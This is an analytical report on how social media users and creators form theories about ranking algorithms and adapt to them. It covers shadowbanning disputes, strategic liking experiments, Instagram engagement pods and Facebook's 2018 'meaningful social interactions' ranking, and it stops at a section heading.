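For *Shadowbanning is not a thing*, Cotter (2023) interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and studied their community's public arguments about shadowbanning. She calls the platforms' denials "black box gaslighting". Because people assume that a company knows its own algorithm best, a denial can make users doubt what they have seen and make sound criticism look ignorant. One vlogger told Bishop that YouTube insisted nothing had happened even when creators sent screenshots. However, a company would also deny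 a false accusation, so a denial is poor evidence either way. In late 2022, Instagram began telling creators when a post had made them ineligible for recommendation, which is close to what many people mean by a shadowban.

Users who expect demotion may avoid a topic or disguise it. On TikTok, many people write "unalive" for "kill" or swap letters for symbols, a practice known as algospeak. In *@lgosp3@k*, young argues that people who believe TikTok's surveillance is comprehensive may censor themselves severely. The belief is hard to correct because someone who writes "unalive" and gets her usual number of views can attribute them to the spelling, and she never posts the plain version to compare. If the plain version would have done just as well, she has made her post harder to understand for no benefit, and a person searching in ordinary words for help with suicidal thoughts may not find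 it.

### TikTok after its sale

In January 2026, a group of mostly American investors, including Oracle, took control of TikTok's US business. Oracle's head, Larry Ellison, is an ally of President Trump. Within days, users complained that TikTok was censoring videos about US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The comedian Meg Stalter said her anti-ICE video would not upload, according to Tubefilter's *Censorship claims, investigations, and alternate apps* (2026). One X user, in a post reproduced by The Deep Dive (2026), accused TikTok of suppressing the Democrats' official account because its latest video showed zero views after earlier ones had reached millions. TheGrio's *Why are people suddenly fleeing TikTok after the recent U.S. takeover?* (2026) describes users who tested the app to prove that the rules had changed and found that they could not send the word "Epstein" in direct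 messages.

TikTok blamed a power cut at a data centre and said that the zeros were a display error. This was plausible, since thousands of users had problems unrelated to politics, such as a main feed that did not update. The power cut is a worse explanation for why some users could not send the word "Epstein" in messages. Michigan Public's *TikTok is investigating why some users can't write 'Epstein' in messages* (2026) reports that the app warned that the message might violate its community guidelines, which a failing server would not normally cause. But when NPR tested the word, some users could send it and others could not, and a deliberate ban would presumably have been more consistent. TikTok said that it had no rule against the name and was still looking for the cause.

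Many people uninstalled TikTok before anyone knew whether it was censoring content. Associated Press' *Censorship questions for TikTok* (2026) cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that daily uninstalls rose 130% from the previous 30 days. Daily users still rose 2%, so the departures had little effect on overall use.

Ibrahim and Girmay later tested whether TikTok was holding back one side in political disputes. For most of April 2026, they recorded hourly views for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts that took sides on Trump, on Israel and Palestine, or on ICE. They measured reach as views per thousand followers. When they pooled all the hourly readings, pro-Palestinian videos appeared to have lower reach, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶, which would normally all but rule out chance. But successive readings of the same video are nearly identical, so the pooled test treated a few dozen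 accounts as many thousands of independent cases. When the researchers used one figure per account, the gap almost disappeared. They also shuffled the accounts between sides at random, which removed any real difference between the sides, and the pooled test still found a significant difference 95% of the time.

The median pro-Palestinian account also had 3.6 times as many followers. Views rise more slowly than follower numbers, so bigger accounts tend to look suppressed when views are measured per follower. A creator who judges her reach this way could wrongly conclude that she is being suppressed as her account grows.

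Ibrahim and Girmay conclude that there was no moderate-to-large suppression of either side, but their data don't rule this out as firmly as that wording suggests. A randomly chosen pro-Trump account would have had wider reach than a randomly chosen anti-Trump account about 54% of the time, with a margin of error running from about 33% to 75%. The audit also can't settle the complaints from January. It began more than two months later and had only 11 accounts for the comparison on ICE, which the researchers consider too few to support a conclusion. Because it compared opposing sides, it would have missed a policy that demoted everyone who mentioned a topic.

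Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, shares and saves per view than those from the opposing side. A creator who dropped these subjects because she wrongly feared a shadowban may have given up some of the posts her viewers valued most.

### Whether disclosure replaces folk theories

Telling users how a feed is ranked can work when the rule is simple. In Popowski and colleagues' experiment, the few participants who worked out exactly how their feed was ranked could predict it almost perfectly. Platforms rarely disclose anything as clear, and users turn what platforms do disclose into new theories. One British vlogger reassured another on Twitter that the algorithm rewarded 15 minutes of video a week, citing "something in the YouTube playbook". The citation gave her claim YouTube's authority, whatever the playbook actually said. People did much the same with X's weights when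 they read them as points for each like or report.

General advice, such as YouTube's suggestion that creators think about viewers instead of the algorithm, fails in a different way. A vlogger whose views have halved wants to know whether YouTube changed something that week, and she can't learn that from the advice. Even a precise explanation can become out of date. DeVito describes an imaginary woman who hides her sexuality from her family and carefully tags her posts so that Facebook won't show them to her relatives. Her theory works well for a month, until Facebook changes the system without telling her, and an old help page could mislead her just as badly.

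The evidence is better for notices about a particular post. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied comments that Facebook had either removed, with a notice to the author, or hidden without one. Removal made authors less likely to post similar comments again, while hiding had no measurable effect. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) extended the second finding to Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, in two randomised trials with 200,000 users. The Facebook comparison can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the removal. Still, people are unlikely to change their behaviour in response to a demotion they never notice, and someone who comments now and then has no view count to watch. Creators do watch their view counts, so they may suspect a shadowban when there isn't one.

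A tool that lets people check for restrictions could correct both mistakes. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X introduced one in August 2026. Such a tool would have to cover every way a platform can reduce reach, or a creator with a clean result could reasonably suspect the methods it leaves out. She would also have to believe the result, and a platform's word may not end suspicion. On the day TikTok blamed its problems on the power cut, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether it was censoring criticism of Trump.

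## How viewers change their clicks and likes when they know what is counted

Many viewers report acting on their theories about a feed, but self-reports can't show how much a given piece of information changes what people click. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* tested experimentally for strategic engagement, which means choosing what to like, click or watch with future recommendations in mind. The researchers told people different things about how a music player learned their tastes, then counted their likes to measure the effect of that information.

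### Enjoyment now or a better feed later

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023), in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, questioned an assumption behind many recommender systems, that a person's reaction to a post depends on the post and not on the algorithm that chose it. The music experiment uses a simplified version of their model. Each response B to a post Z, such as watching to the end without liking, gives the viewer some enjoyment U(Z, B). A naive viewer picks the response she enjoys most now:

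naive: choose B to maximise U(Z, B)

A strategic viewer considers all T posts she expects to see:

strategic: choose a way of responding that maximises the expected total U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Her early responses affect which posts come later, through the algorithm as she believes it to be. She may be wrong about it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a viewer would get 3 points of enjoyment from a cat video. She expects to see ten more posts worth 2 points each, but believes that watching the video will fill her feed with cats and reduce each of those posts to 1.5 points. She would gain 3 points by watching but lose 5 on the later posts, so she scrolls past the video. If she expected only four more posts, she would lose 2 points on them, so she would watch. If she believed that the platform counted likes and ignored watch time, she could watch the video without liking it and lose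 nothing.

The experiment varied what viewers believed the algorithm counted and how much they had to gain later. Both should affect behaviour only if viewers are strategic, because a naive viewer would watch the video in every case.

### The music player

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Participants spent two five-minute sessions using a custom music player that let them like, dislike, skip and restart songs.

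At the start, the researchers told half of the participants that the player would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Everyone then did a warm-up session, behaving as they would on Spotify or Pandora. Before the next session, some participants read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The rest got the warm-up instructions again.

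The music player chose songs at random, regardless of what participants did. On a real platform, someone who likes more songs soon gets different songs, so an analyst can't easily separate her opinion of the songs from her attempts to influence what the feed plays next.

Participants who read that likes and dislikes counted gave an average of 11.7, compared with 6.4 for those who read that listening time counted. The paper reports 1.9 times as many, although these averages give a ratio of about 1.8. The table shows the effect of each message.

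| Outcome | Likes count, compared with no description | Listening time counts, compared with no description | Recommendations promised, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes and dislikes | +2.9 | −3.0 | +3.6 |
| Skips within five seconds | no clear change | no clear change | +3.0 |
| Other clicks on the player | no clear change | no clear change | +6.9 |
| Average time per song | no clear change | no clear change | about a fifth shorter |
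| Variation in time per song | smaller, but not significantly | larger, but not significantly | about a quarter smaller |

Although nobody told them that likes didn't matter, people who read that listening time was counted gave fewer likes and dislikes than people who read no description. People probably already use likes to steer recommendations, as they would on Spotify, and this group saw less point in doing so.

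A strategic listener who thinks listening time counts should stay longer on songs she wants more of and leave others sooner. That would increase the variation in listening time without necessarily changing the average. The results were in that direction, but chance could explain them. Listening time is probably harder to use as a signal than likes, because a like takes one click, while a dull song takes up part of a five-minute session.

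People who expected recommendations rated more songs and moved through them faster. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to teach the algorithm, as the model predicts. The promise of recommendations led people who used music apps more than once a week to give 4.7 more likes and dislikes, compared with 1.5 more among the others. Frequent users presumably had more to gain from good recommendations. Participants under 35 responded mainly by skipping more, and older ones by rating more. The proportion of people who hardly clicked anything was about the same with or without the promise, so some participants may not have responded to it at all.

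### Were participants just being obliging?

People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, and "the algorithm pays attention to likes" could sound like a request for likes. The researchers argue that this can't explain their results. Each participant read only one description of the study's purpose, and it didn't mention any buttons, yet the promise of recommendations changed how often people skipped, clicked and rated. That change is the paper's best evidence that people were acting to influence later recommendations.

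Their other arguments are weaker. They point out that the listening-time group gave fewer likes, even though its description hadn't mentioned likes. But people trying to please the researchers might also give fewer likes after a hint about listening time. They also cite a change in how much listening time varied in the likes group, but this was not significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Finally, they argue that a wish to please wouldn't make younger and older people respond differently, but the age difference was statistically clear only for skips.

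The descriptions had about the same effect on the half of the sample that expected recommendations as on the half that didn't. This doesn't fit the strategic explanation well, because if people followed the descriptions to get better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have followed them more closely. The researchers suggest that people who want good recommendations rely on likes whatever they read, because they already believe that likes matter most. That doesn't explain why people who expected no recommendations also followed the descriptions. They may have acted out of habit, a wish to record their tastes accurately, or a wish to please. The experiment shows that telling people what counts changes what they click, but the reason is less clear.

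The effect of a real disclosure would probably be smaller. Participants read a short, clear description just before using the player, whereas few viewers open a help page about ranking. Likes on social media can also be messages to friends, and people may not want to withhold them to get a better feed. The experiment also did not test whether strategic engagement works, since the songs were random.

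### How common it is elsewhere

The figure of nearly half of participants adapting their behaviour on other platforms is a rough estimate, based on a survey question asked after the experiment. The researchers used ChatGPT to sort the written answers, and it classed 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and 25% as unclear. They ran the classification ten times, and the strategic share varied widely, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree.

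In their answers, two participants described giving a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they disliked because they wanted more rock or punk. Another likes YouTube videos they don't enjoy, and leaves some playing in an empty room, so that the algorithm can't pigeonhole them. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts.

*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), published before the experiment, predicted that strategic behaviour by users, "if existent at all", would be limited, partly because people can't reason well about such complex systems. The experiment suggests that users can respond strategically without such reasoning, since one sentence telling them what counts changed how often they pressed a button.

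### What a like means afterwards

The likes group rated almost twice as many songs as the listening-time group, although both groups' songs came from the same random pool. An analyst who didn't know what each group had read might wrongly conclude that the likes group had stronger feelings about the music. A platform could make a similar mistake when it tests a new algorithm. More likes would normally count in the algorithm's favour, but the researchers point out that people may be liking more posts to correct recommendations that have got worse.

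The extra likes could still be useful if a disclosure persuades viewers who rarely rate posts to do so honestly, because the platform would learn more about their tastes. But when someone who likes the genre gives a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they dislike, the rating misrepresents their opinion of the song. The researchers didn't compare likes with what participants thought of each song, so they can't say whether the descriptions made likes more or less informative.

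Likes from before and after a disclosure are not directly comparable, and a model trained on the old ones may make wrong predictions from the new ones until engineers retrain it. The platform knows when it published the disclosure, but a folk theory about the ranking can spread among users and change what they mean by a like without the platform noticing.

### Viewers with minority tastes

Strategic engagement can burden some viewers more than others. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) models a platform that shows each new viewer a random mixture of posts, uses what she watches to estimate which group she belongs to, and then recommends one kind of post. In the paper's main example, a majority and a minority each have a favourite kind of post, and both also like mainstream posts. Viewers care twice as much about the later recommendations as about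 the first mixture.

Suppose most viewers like football, a minority likes chess, and everyone likes dog videos. If a chess fan watches dog videos before any chess, her record looks like a football fan's, and the platform will recommend football. A chess fan who knows this skips dog videos she would have enjoyed. A football fan can watch whatever he likes, because his natural choices already lead the platform to recommend football.

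In this model, the platform and its viewers have the same goals. The problem arises because viewers know the ranking rule as if the platform had fully disclosed it, while the platform assumes their behaviour reflects their true tastes. Haupt and colleagues prove that a platform that anticipates strategic behaviour can serve its viewers at least as well, but it would need to know how common each taste is.

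They also conclude that the minority will watch everything in its niche, including posts it dislikes. Under the ranking rule in their example, the chess fan has no reason to do this, because skipping the dog posts is enough to identify her. Even so, some people in their survey reported interacting with posts they didn't much like to get more of the same type.

Chess fans who avoid dog videos also make things harder for other chess fans. Their avoidance means that few people who watch dog videos are chess fans, so the platform is more likely to show football to a chess fan who does watch them. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups of viewers, nobody in the minority would be worse off, and some might be better off, if the whole minority stopped behaving strategically.

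A survey covered 100 American TikTok users, who were older than TikTok's typical audience. About 60% said they took steps to shape their feeds. Around 30% said they would watch a wider range of videos if TikTok had a private mode that didn't record what they watched, some because they didn't want certain videos to clog their feeds.

One proposed remedy is itself a disclosure. The platform would promise that watching universally popular posts won't affect recommendations, so a chess fan could enjoy posts about dogs without being shown more of them as a result. The promise would work only if viewers believed it, and the platform would lose some information and might misjudge more viewers later.

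### Engaging for other people's feeds

Some viewers try to change what other people see. In a survey for *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 of 100 people said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence others' feeds. TikTok users have organised campaigns to boost books by marginalised authors.

The paper's model shows how such a campaign could succeed. A recommender has only some of the ratings people could give, and estimates the rest from the strongest patterns of taste. If a minority's tastes form too weak a pattern, the recommender discards it and offers the minority popular items instead. If enough other users inflate their ratings of a niche item, the pattern becomes strong enough to keep, and the item reaches the people who want it. But if the campaigners rate it above their own favourites, they may start getting it too.

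To calculate a suitable rating, viewers would need facts that platforms rarely publish, such as how weak a pattern can be before the recommender discards it. Disclosing these facts could help, although the researchers prove that reasonably close estimates would also work.

The researchers simulated a simpler campaign with reading records from Goodreads, a site where people list and review books. They trained a language model to recommend young-adult books, then trained others on altered records in which 80% of the readers of popular books also supported ten little-known titles. The model trained on the original records recommended Allan Stratton's book to 2 of the 21 test readers who had chosen it. The model trained on the records with the lightest campaigning recommended it to all 21, with almost the same overall accuracy. A real campaign is unlikely to recruit 80% of mainstream readers.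 The researchers expect smaller campaigns to work but give no results for them. The simulation also doesn't account for the time campaigners spend on items they don't want.

### When people see their own scores

If a platform shows viewers the interests it has inferred for them and they start to act accordingly, even a wrong inference could come true. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this idea in a game about money. An investor could give 10 units to a borrower, who received 30 and decided how much to return. A machine-learning model used a questionnaire to predict whether each borrower would return more than 10.

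The study had 566 borrowers in several groups. Those who heard nothing about a prediction returned 12.15 units on average. In the main test group, borrowers knew that the investor would see the prediction. Before learning what it was, they chose to return 13.45 units if it was favourable and 9.13 if it was unfavourable.

Wrong predictions caused most of the change. Compared with similar borrowers who heard no prediction, those inclined to repay returned 30.9% less when the prediction was unfavourable, and those not inclined to repay returned 32.4% more when it was favourable. Correct predictions had no significant effect. Bauer and Gill judged borrowers' inclinations from a survey question that was right about only 63% of those who heard no prediction, so their split between correct and wrong predictions is approximate.

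Seeing a prediction also affected borrowers who knew the investor hadn't seen it. Bauer and Gill attribute this to anchoring, in which people use a number or label they have seen as a starting point for their own judgement. Borrowers returned even less when the investor had seen an unfavourable prediction and invested anyway, perhaps because they could tell themselves the investor didn't expect much back.

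This excuse has no obvious equivalent in a feed, because viewers have no investor to disappoint, but anchoring might have one. Someone who sees "street style" among her inferred interests might watch the next video about it more closely, and the platform would then count her attention as confirmation of the interest. A one-off game about money is weak evidence for this. Borrowers also couldn't correct the prediction, whereas an Instagram user can remove the topic.

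### Direct controls instead of signals

If viewers ration their likes because they have no better way to influence the feed, direct controls should help. *PILOT* (2025) argues that they would, noting that people may avoid posts they would otherwise engage with for fear of changing their recommendations. Haupt and colleagues' model supports this, because a viewer who can edit a list or tap "not interested" doesn't have to skip an enjoyable video to influence the feed. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* also predicts that people will put less effort into manipulating recommendations if they can state their preferences and get explanations in return.

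Feed controls can also help people whose habits conflict with their goals. *Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that viewers write instructions in ordinary language and keep them in an editable log, with buttons to strengthen or weaken each one. Viewers who try to steer their feed through clicks and likes have to resist every tempting video. With the log, they could write one instruction and adjust it later.

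Separate controls for choosing content could make ratings easier to interpret. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), participants gave a thumbs-up to news articles they enjoyed, and some also had sliders for topics and political stance. Someone who can use a slider to ask for more science has less reason to give a dull science article a thumbs-up.

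According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), most tools for controlling feeds remove unwanted content, so people who want more of something may still have to signal it with likes. On the social network Bluesky, however, users can build their own ranking from topics, keywords and authors with outside tools such as Skyfeed and Graze. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) finds solid evidence in earlier research that control makes people more satisfied, even when recommendations become less accurate. It also warns that control is useless to people who sense that something is wrong but don't know what they want to change.

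Controls also can't replace strategic engagement if the platform lets behaviour override them. This may happen on TikTok, where Kaplan and colleagues found relapses when accounts went back to watching a topic. A viewer who wants an occasional steak video without a feed full of steak would still have to limit what she watches. Instagram's editable list would have the same weakness if watching a few videos could restore a topic she had removed.

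To free a viewer from having to steer her feed through clicks and likes, the platform would have to give her stated choices priority and tell her so. It might then keep following a choice she had forgotten or no longer meant. Researchers could test whether the benefit outweighs this risk by repeating the music experiment and giving half of the participants an editable list of genres. If the list works as a substitute for steering with likes, those participants should be less likely than the others to give a thumbs-up to songs they dislike.

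## How creators and publishers change what they post

Viewers who learn which signals a platform uses to rank posts can improve their own feeds. Creators can use the same information to reach more people and, if they sell advertising or get a share of the platform's revenue, to earn more. They can also tell sooner whether a tactic works, because the platform shows them a view count for every post, while viewers get no such record of what happens when they withhold a like.

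Tactics also spread between creators. When one creator finds a kind of title that gets more clicks, thousands can copy it, and viewers who have never heard of ranking weights will see the results. Creators can also pay someone else to do the work. *From threat to opportunity* (2025) describes a business model it calls "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". These are reasons to expect creators to respond more strongly than viewers. The evidence that they do comes mainly from what creators report about themselves and from leaked company documents. Both are harder to interpret than an experiment.

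### Learning the rules on Instagram

Instagram announced in early 2016 that it would start ranking its feed, but told users little about how. In *Playing the visibility game*, Cotter (2019) used this as a natural setting for studying how people work out the rules. From September 2017 to January 2018, she read discussions in Facebook groups for Instagram influencers, whose followings ranged from a few hundred people to a few hundred thousand. The influencers treated research as part of their job, reading marketing blogs, comparing notes and running what they called A/B tests, which usually meant trying two strategies and comparing the results.

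Most of the influencers agreed that likes and comments bring a post more views, more views bring followers, and followers supply more likes and comments. They disagreed about how to use this. The influencers Cotter calls relational believed that Instagram could detect genuine relationships, so they answered comments, commented on other people's posts and tried to make original content. Those she calls simulators believed that they could fake the signs of a relationship. Some followed strangers in the hope of being followed back, then unfollowed those who didn't.

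Simulators relied on bots until Instagram banned many of the bot services and their customers. They then turned to pods, private message groups whose members like and comment on each other's new posts. Digiday's *Podghazi* reports that pods had at most 30 members, Instagram's limit for a group chat. According to Marketing Dive, influencers typically went from about two comments a day to between 40 and 100 after joining. A pod of 30 can supply 29 comments on each post, so much of that increase may have come from the pod and not from new viewers. Some pods set a minimum number of words per comment so that the algorithm would treat the comments as real.

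Pods are a clear case of gaming because they don't make the posts any better. But Cotter prefers to say that influencers are "playing the visibility game", because calling it gaming the system blames the influencers and overlooks the company that sets the rules. Her study shows that the same information can lead to opposite tactics. A creator who learns that comments count may start answering her followers or may join a pod. Cotter read what influencers wrote and didn't track their accounts, so she can't say which tactic brought more views. People who join groups to discuss the algorithm are also probably more interested in tactics than most creators.

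### Who decides which tactics are fair

In 2019, the communication scholars Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund examined how platforms distinguish legitimate optimisation from manipulation. According to Rutgers University's *Platforms Can't Settle on Appropriate Engagement-Boosting Practices*, they argue that the rules reflect the companies' power and commercial interests more than any coherent idea of what manipulation is. They call this "platform paternalism". Petre told AdExchanger that the companies come across as benevolent guardians of a meritocracy and their users as deviants, which hides that the companies are protecting their own income.

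Facebook's advice to publishers in early 2018 shows how fine the distinction between encouraging discussion and engagement bait can be. *Facebook webinar re* (Berke, 2018) contains notes on a session in which the company recommended live video and personal replies to comments as ways to start a discussion. It also warned publishers against engagement bait, but said they could ask followers to switch on a setting called "See First". Readers of the notes asked whether a reminder to vote in an election would count as bait. One had worked for Keurig, which makes coffee machines, and used to ask for engagement in a way that gave fans a real say, by having them vote on colours for a machine the company would then produce. Another joked that publishers should post typos because people can't resist pointing them out, which would be pure gaming even though the post wouldn't ask for engagement.

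Instagram's self-interest doesn't explain every rule, since viewers lose as much as the company does when a pod pushes dull posts up their feeds. Petre and her colleagues' criticism applies better where the company's interests conflict with viewers', as with links, which help people check a claim but take them out of the app.

### Titles, replies and missing links

Many creators on X leave links out of their posts because they believe that X demotes posts containing them. *Twitter Thoughts For You* (thezvi, 2026) collects the arguments. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, says X fixed this in 2025, but few of the people quoted believe him. A small test by Philippe Lemoine suggests that X did remove an explicit penalty in the spring or summer of 2025, but that posts with links still tend to do badly. A likely reason is that people who leave to read an article aren't there to like or reply to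 the post.

A creator who omits links because of a penalty that no longer exists may therefore still be making the right choice, even if X publishes proof that the penalty is gone. Viewers are worse off without the links. Alan Cole, one of the X users thezvi quotes, complains that popular accounts cite major newspapers for credibility but don't link to the articles.

Creators can learn other tactics without disclosure too. David Perell, who interviews people about writing on YouTube, used to write a new, accurate title for each video. When his views fell, he tried several things and found, from his view counts alone, that titles of the form "How to Write ___ Well" worked. He estimates that they make people only 0.5% to 1% more likely to click, yet he credits them with rapid growth. He also thinks they are worse for his viewers. This is one creator's account, and something else may have helped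 his channel.

In one essay, thezvi writes that his rare viral posts on X were all slightly toxic and left room for readers to tell him he was wrong. His long articles, which don't provoke anyone, get few likes. He asks readers to reply to those articles, ideally thoughtfully, because replies have an outsized effect on their reach. He dislikes what the ranking does to X, but he asks for engagement anyway because his competitors will get it one way or another.

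### A small model of clickbait and quality

Researchers model this competition as a game in which each creator decides what to make based on what the others make. They look for an equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing only their own content. In the model in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators can put effort into both quality and tricks. Both increase engagement, but viewers enjoy only the quality, and they won't watch a video if its tricks annoy them too much.

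In a simplified example with invented numbers, two creators compete for the top place in a feed, which is worth 12 units of effort to each. Each point of quality takes 2 units of effort. Engagement is quality plus tricks, and the viewer's benefit is quality minus tricks. The viewer scrolls past any video with more tricks than quality. The table shows the most engaging video a creator can make with 12 units of effort.

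| Cost of a trick | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

In the first two rows, a creator who made an honest video of quality 6 would lose to a rival who used tricks. But the viewer would leave if the rival relied on tricks alone, so quality and tricks rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove a similar result in their fuller model and find the same correlation in Twitter data. The posts that use the most tricks may therefore be among the better made.

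Making tricks harder can lower the quality of posts. When the effort a trick takes rises from 0 to 1, creators have less effort left for quality, which falls from 6 to 4. They give up tricks altogether only when a trick takes more effort than a point of quality. Quality can also fall this way in the full model. Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by engagement can leave viewers worse off than showing them posts at random.

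*Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2023) shows that competition can lead creators to specialise when viewers' tastes differ, with each serving a different audience. One of Cotter's influencers, however, complained of seeing the same five unoriginal images everywhere. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron and colleagues, 2023) finds that technical choices inside the recommender can change which posts creators end up making, or whether they settle on anything.

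These models assume that creators already know which posts will do well. In practice, creators have to learn this from an announcement or by trial and error. The best-documented case began at Facebook in 2018.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Internal documents described by Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* show that the company quickly drew up a plan that December to rank posts by a new metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). Mark Zuckerberg announced on 11 January 2018 that he was changing his product teams' goal from helping people find "relevant content" to helping them have more meaningful interactions, Fortune (2018) reported. He presented the change as good for users' well-being and said he expected them to spend less time on Facebook.

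Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that posts from friends and family would move up, along with posts that led to back-and-forth discussion. Pages whose posts drew few comments or reactions could expect the largest losses. He recommended live video, which got six times as many interactions as ordinary video, and said that Facebook would continue to demote engagement bait. He didn't say how much each signal would count. At a webinar three weeks later, publishers learned that a share was one of the strongest signals, that exchanges between two people counted for more than those between a person and a page, and that tagging someone didn't count.

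The numbers came out in 2021, when *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a large set of leaked documents. According to Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Facebook measured the success of the change with a points system:

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

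Facebook then multiplied the points by different amounts depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. It ordered the feed to produce as many of these interactions as it could.

Facebook's ranking could give an angry comment as many points as a kind one. CBS News reports that people who commented to express displeasure didn't realise Facebook would treat this as meaningful engagement and show them more of the same. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official about a post listing things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying. It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If just a tenth of the comments counted as significant, they would have been worth 48,000 likes before any multipliers. Peretti wrote that BuzzFeed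 struggled to get attention for its news videos and its articles about animals and self-care, and that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

Political parties told Facebook much the same. In an internal report of April 2019, two Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the algorithm change. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and said they tried to avoid such attacks, but in the end "you use what works". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well after the change, and that the angry emoji dominated many pages.

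The change partly succeeded by Facebook's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that it had slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. However, surveys that summer found that many users thought their feeds had got worse. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts for being likely to attract comments and shares further down a chain of reshares. Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend this to other subjects if doing so would substantially reduce MSI. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, according to Platformer's *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*.

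The evidence about publishers and parties comes from sources that had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic and had reason to complain about any change that reduced it. The parties were explaining their own bad behaviour and could blame the algorithm to excuse it. But parties in several countries are unlikely to have all invented the same excuse, and Facebook's data scientists took the complaints seriously.

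### The announcement or the ranking?

Facebook announced the change and altered the ranking within a few months, so either could have caused what publishers did next. The ranking probably caused their loss of traffic, because a publisher that had never read the announcement would still have lost readers if Facebook showed its posts to fewer people. In the first half of 2018, traffic was lower than in the previous six months by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at the local news site Topix. These figures cover all traffic, so Facebook may not account for the whole decline.

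The turn to outrage also looks like a response to how posts performed rather than to the announcement. Publishers who followed its advice literally would have made more live video and answered more comments. The announcement did not recommend attacking opponents. Peretti based his complaint on BuzzFeed's own numbers and on how other publishers' posts were doing, and the Spanish parties could have learned that attacks worked without knowing Facebook had changed anything.

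The announcement may still have affected what publishers posted. After January 2018, they knew that Facebook had deliberately favoured discussion and would probably continue to, so it was worth testing what got people to comment. The Polish party gave the algorithm change as its reason for changing what it posted, and it would have had more trouble identifying that reason without an announcement.

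Some of the anger had other causes. Nieman Lab recalls a 2017 report that highly political publishers were already good at making readers angry. Hagey and Horwitz cite research showing that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose 43% in the 15 months from autumn 2017. That period followed clashes over Catalan independence, so the increase can't be attributed to Facebook's ranking alone.

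Facebook seems to have had part of the data needed to separate these causes. Gizmodo lists a leaked document titled "Surveying The 2018 Relevance Ranking Holdout", and a holdout is normally a group of users a company keeps on the old system. Comparing them with everyone else would show how the new ranking changed people's feeds, but not how it changed what publishers posted, because BuzzFeed wrote the same posts for both groups. To measure the effect of the announcement, Facebook would have had to brief some publishers and not others while ranking all their posts the same way.

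### What X's ranking shows people

A creator's incentive to provoke replies depends on whether the ranking still favours posts that get them. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues examined this on X in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). In September and October 2024, 715 American users installed a browser extension that collected posts from their For You and Following feeds, the latter containing only accounts they had chosen. The researchers scored the posts on 19 values, such as humility and hedonism, and compared the scores with each user's answers to a questionnaire about the same values, according to Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026).

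Posts from followed accounts matched what people said they valued, but the posts that the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to go against those values. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) quotes Epstein as saying that the mismatch between people's values and the posts they engaged with appeared in replies. Replies were only 6.8% of interactions, but the researchers think the algorithm learned disproportionately from them. Stanford HAI's summary says more broadly that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but Epstein's explanation supports the narrower claim about replies.

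The pattern was stronger among Democrats. Epstein doesn't know why, but suggests that X may have more right-wing content or that Democrats may be more inclined to argue with it. The study was observational, so it can't prove that replying to infuriating posts brought people more of them. But the results are consistent with those of Milli and colleagues, who found on Twitter in 2023 that ranking by engagement amplified hostile posts.

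So a creator's post can gain reach by annoying the people who see it. But the study followed viewers, so it doesn't show whether anyone wrote more annoying posts as a result. X has also replaced its ranking model since 2024, so the advantage may now be larger or smaller.

### Payments for attention

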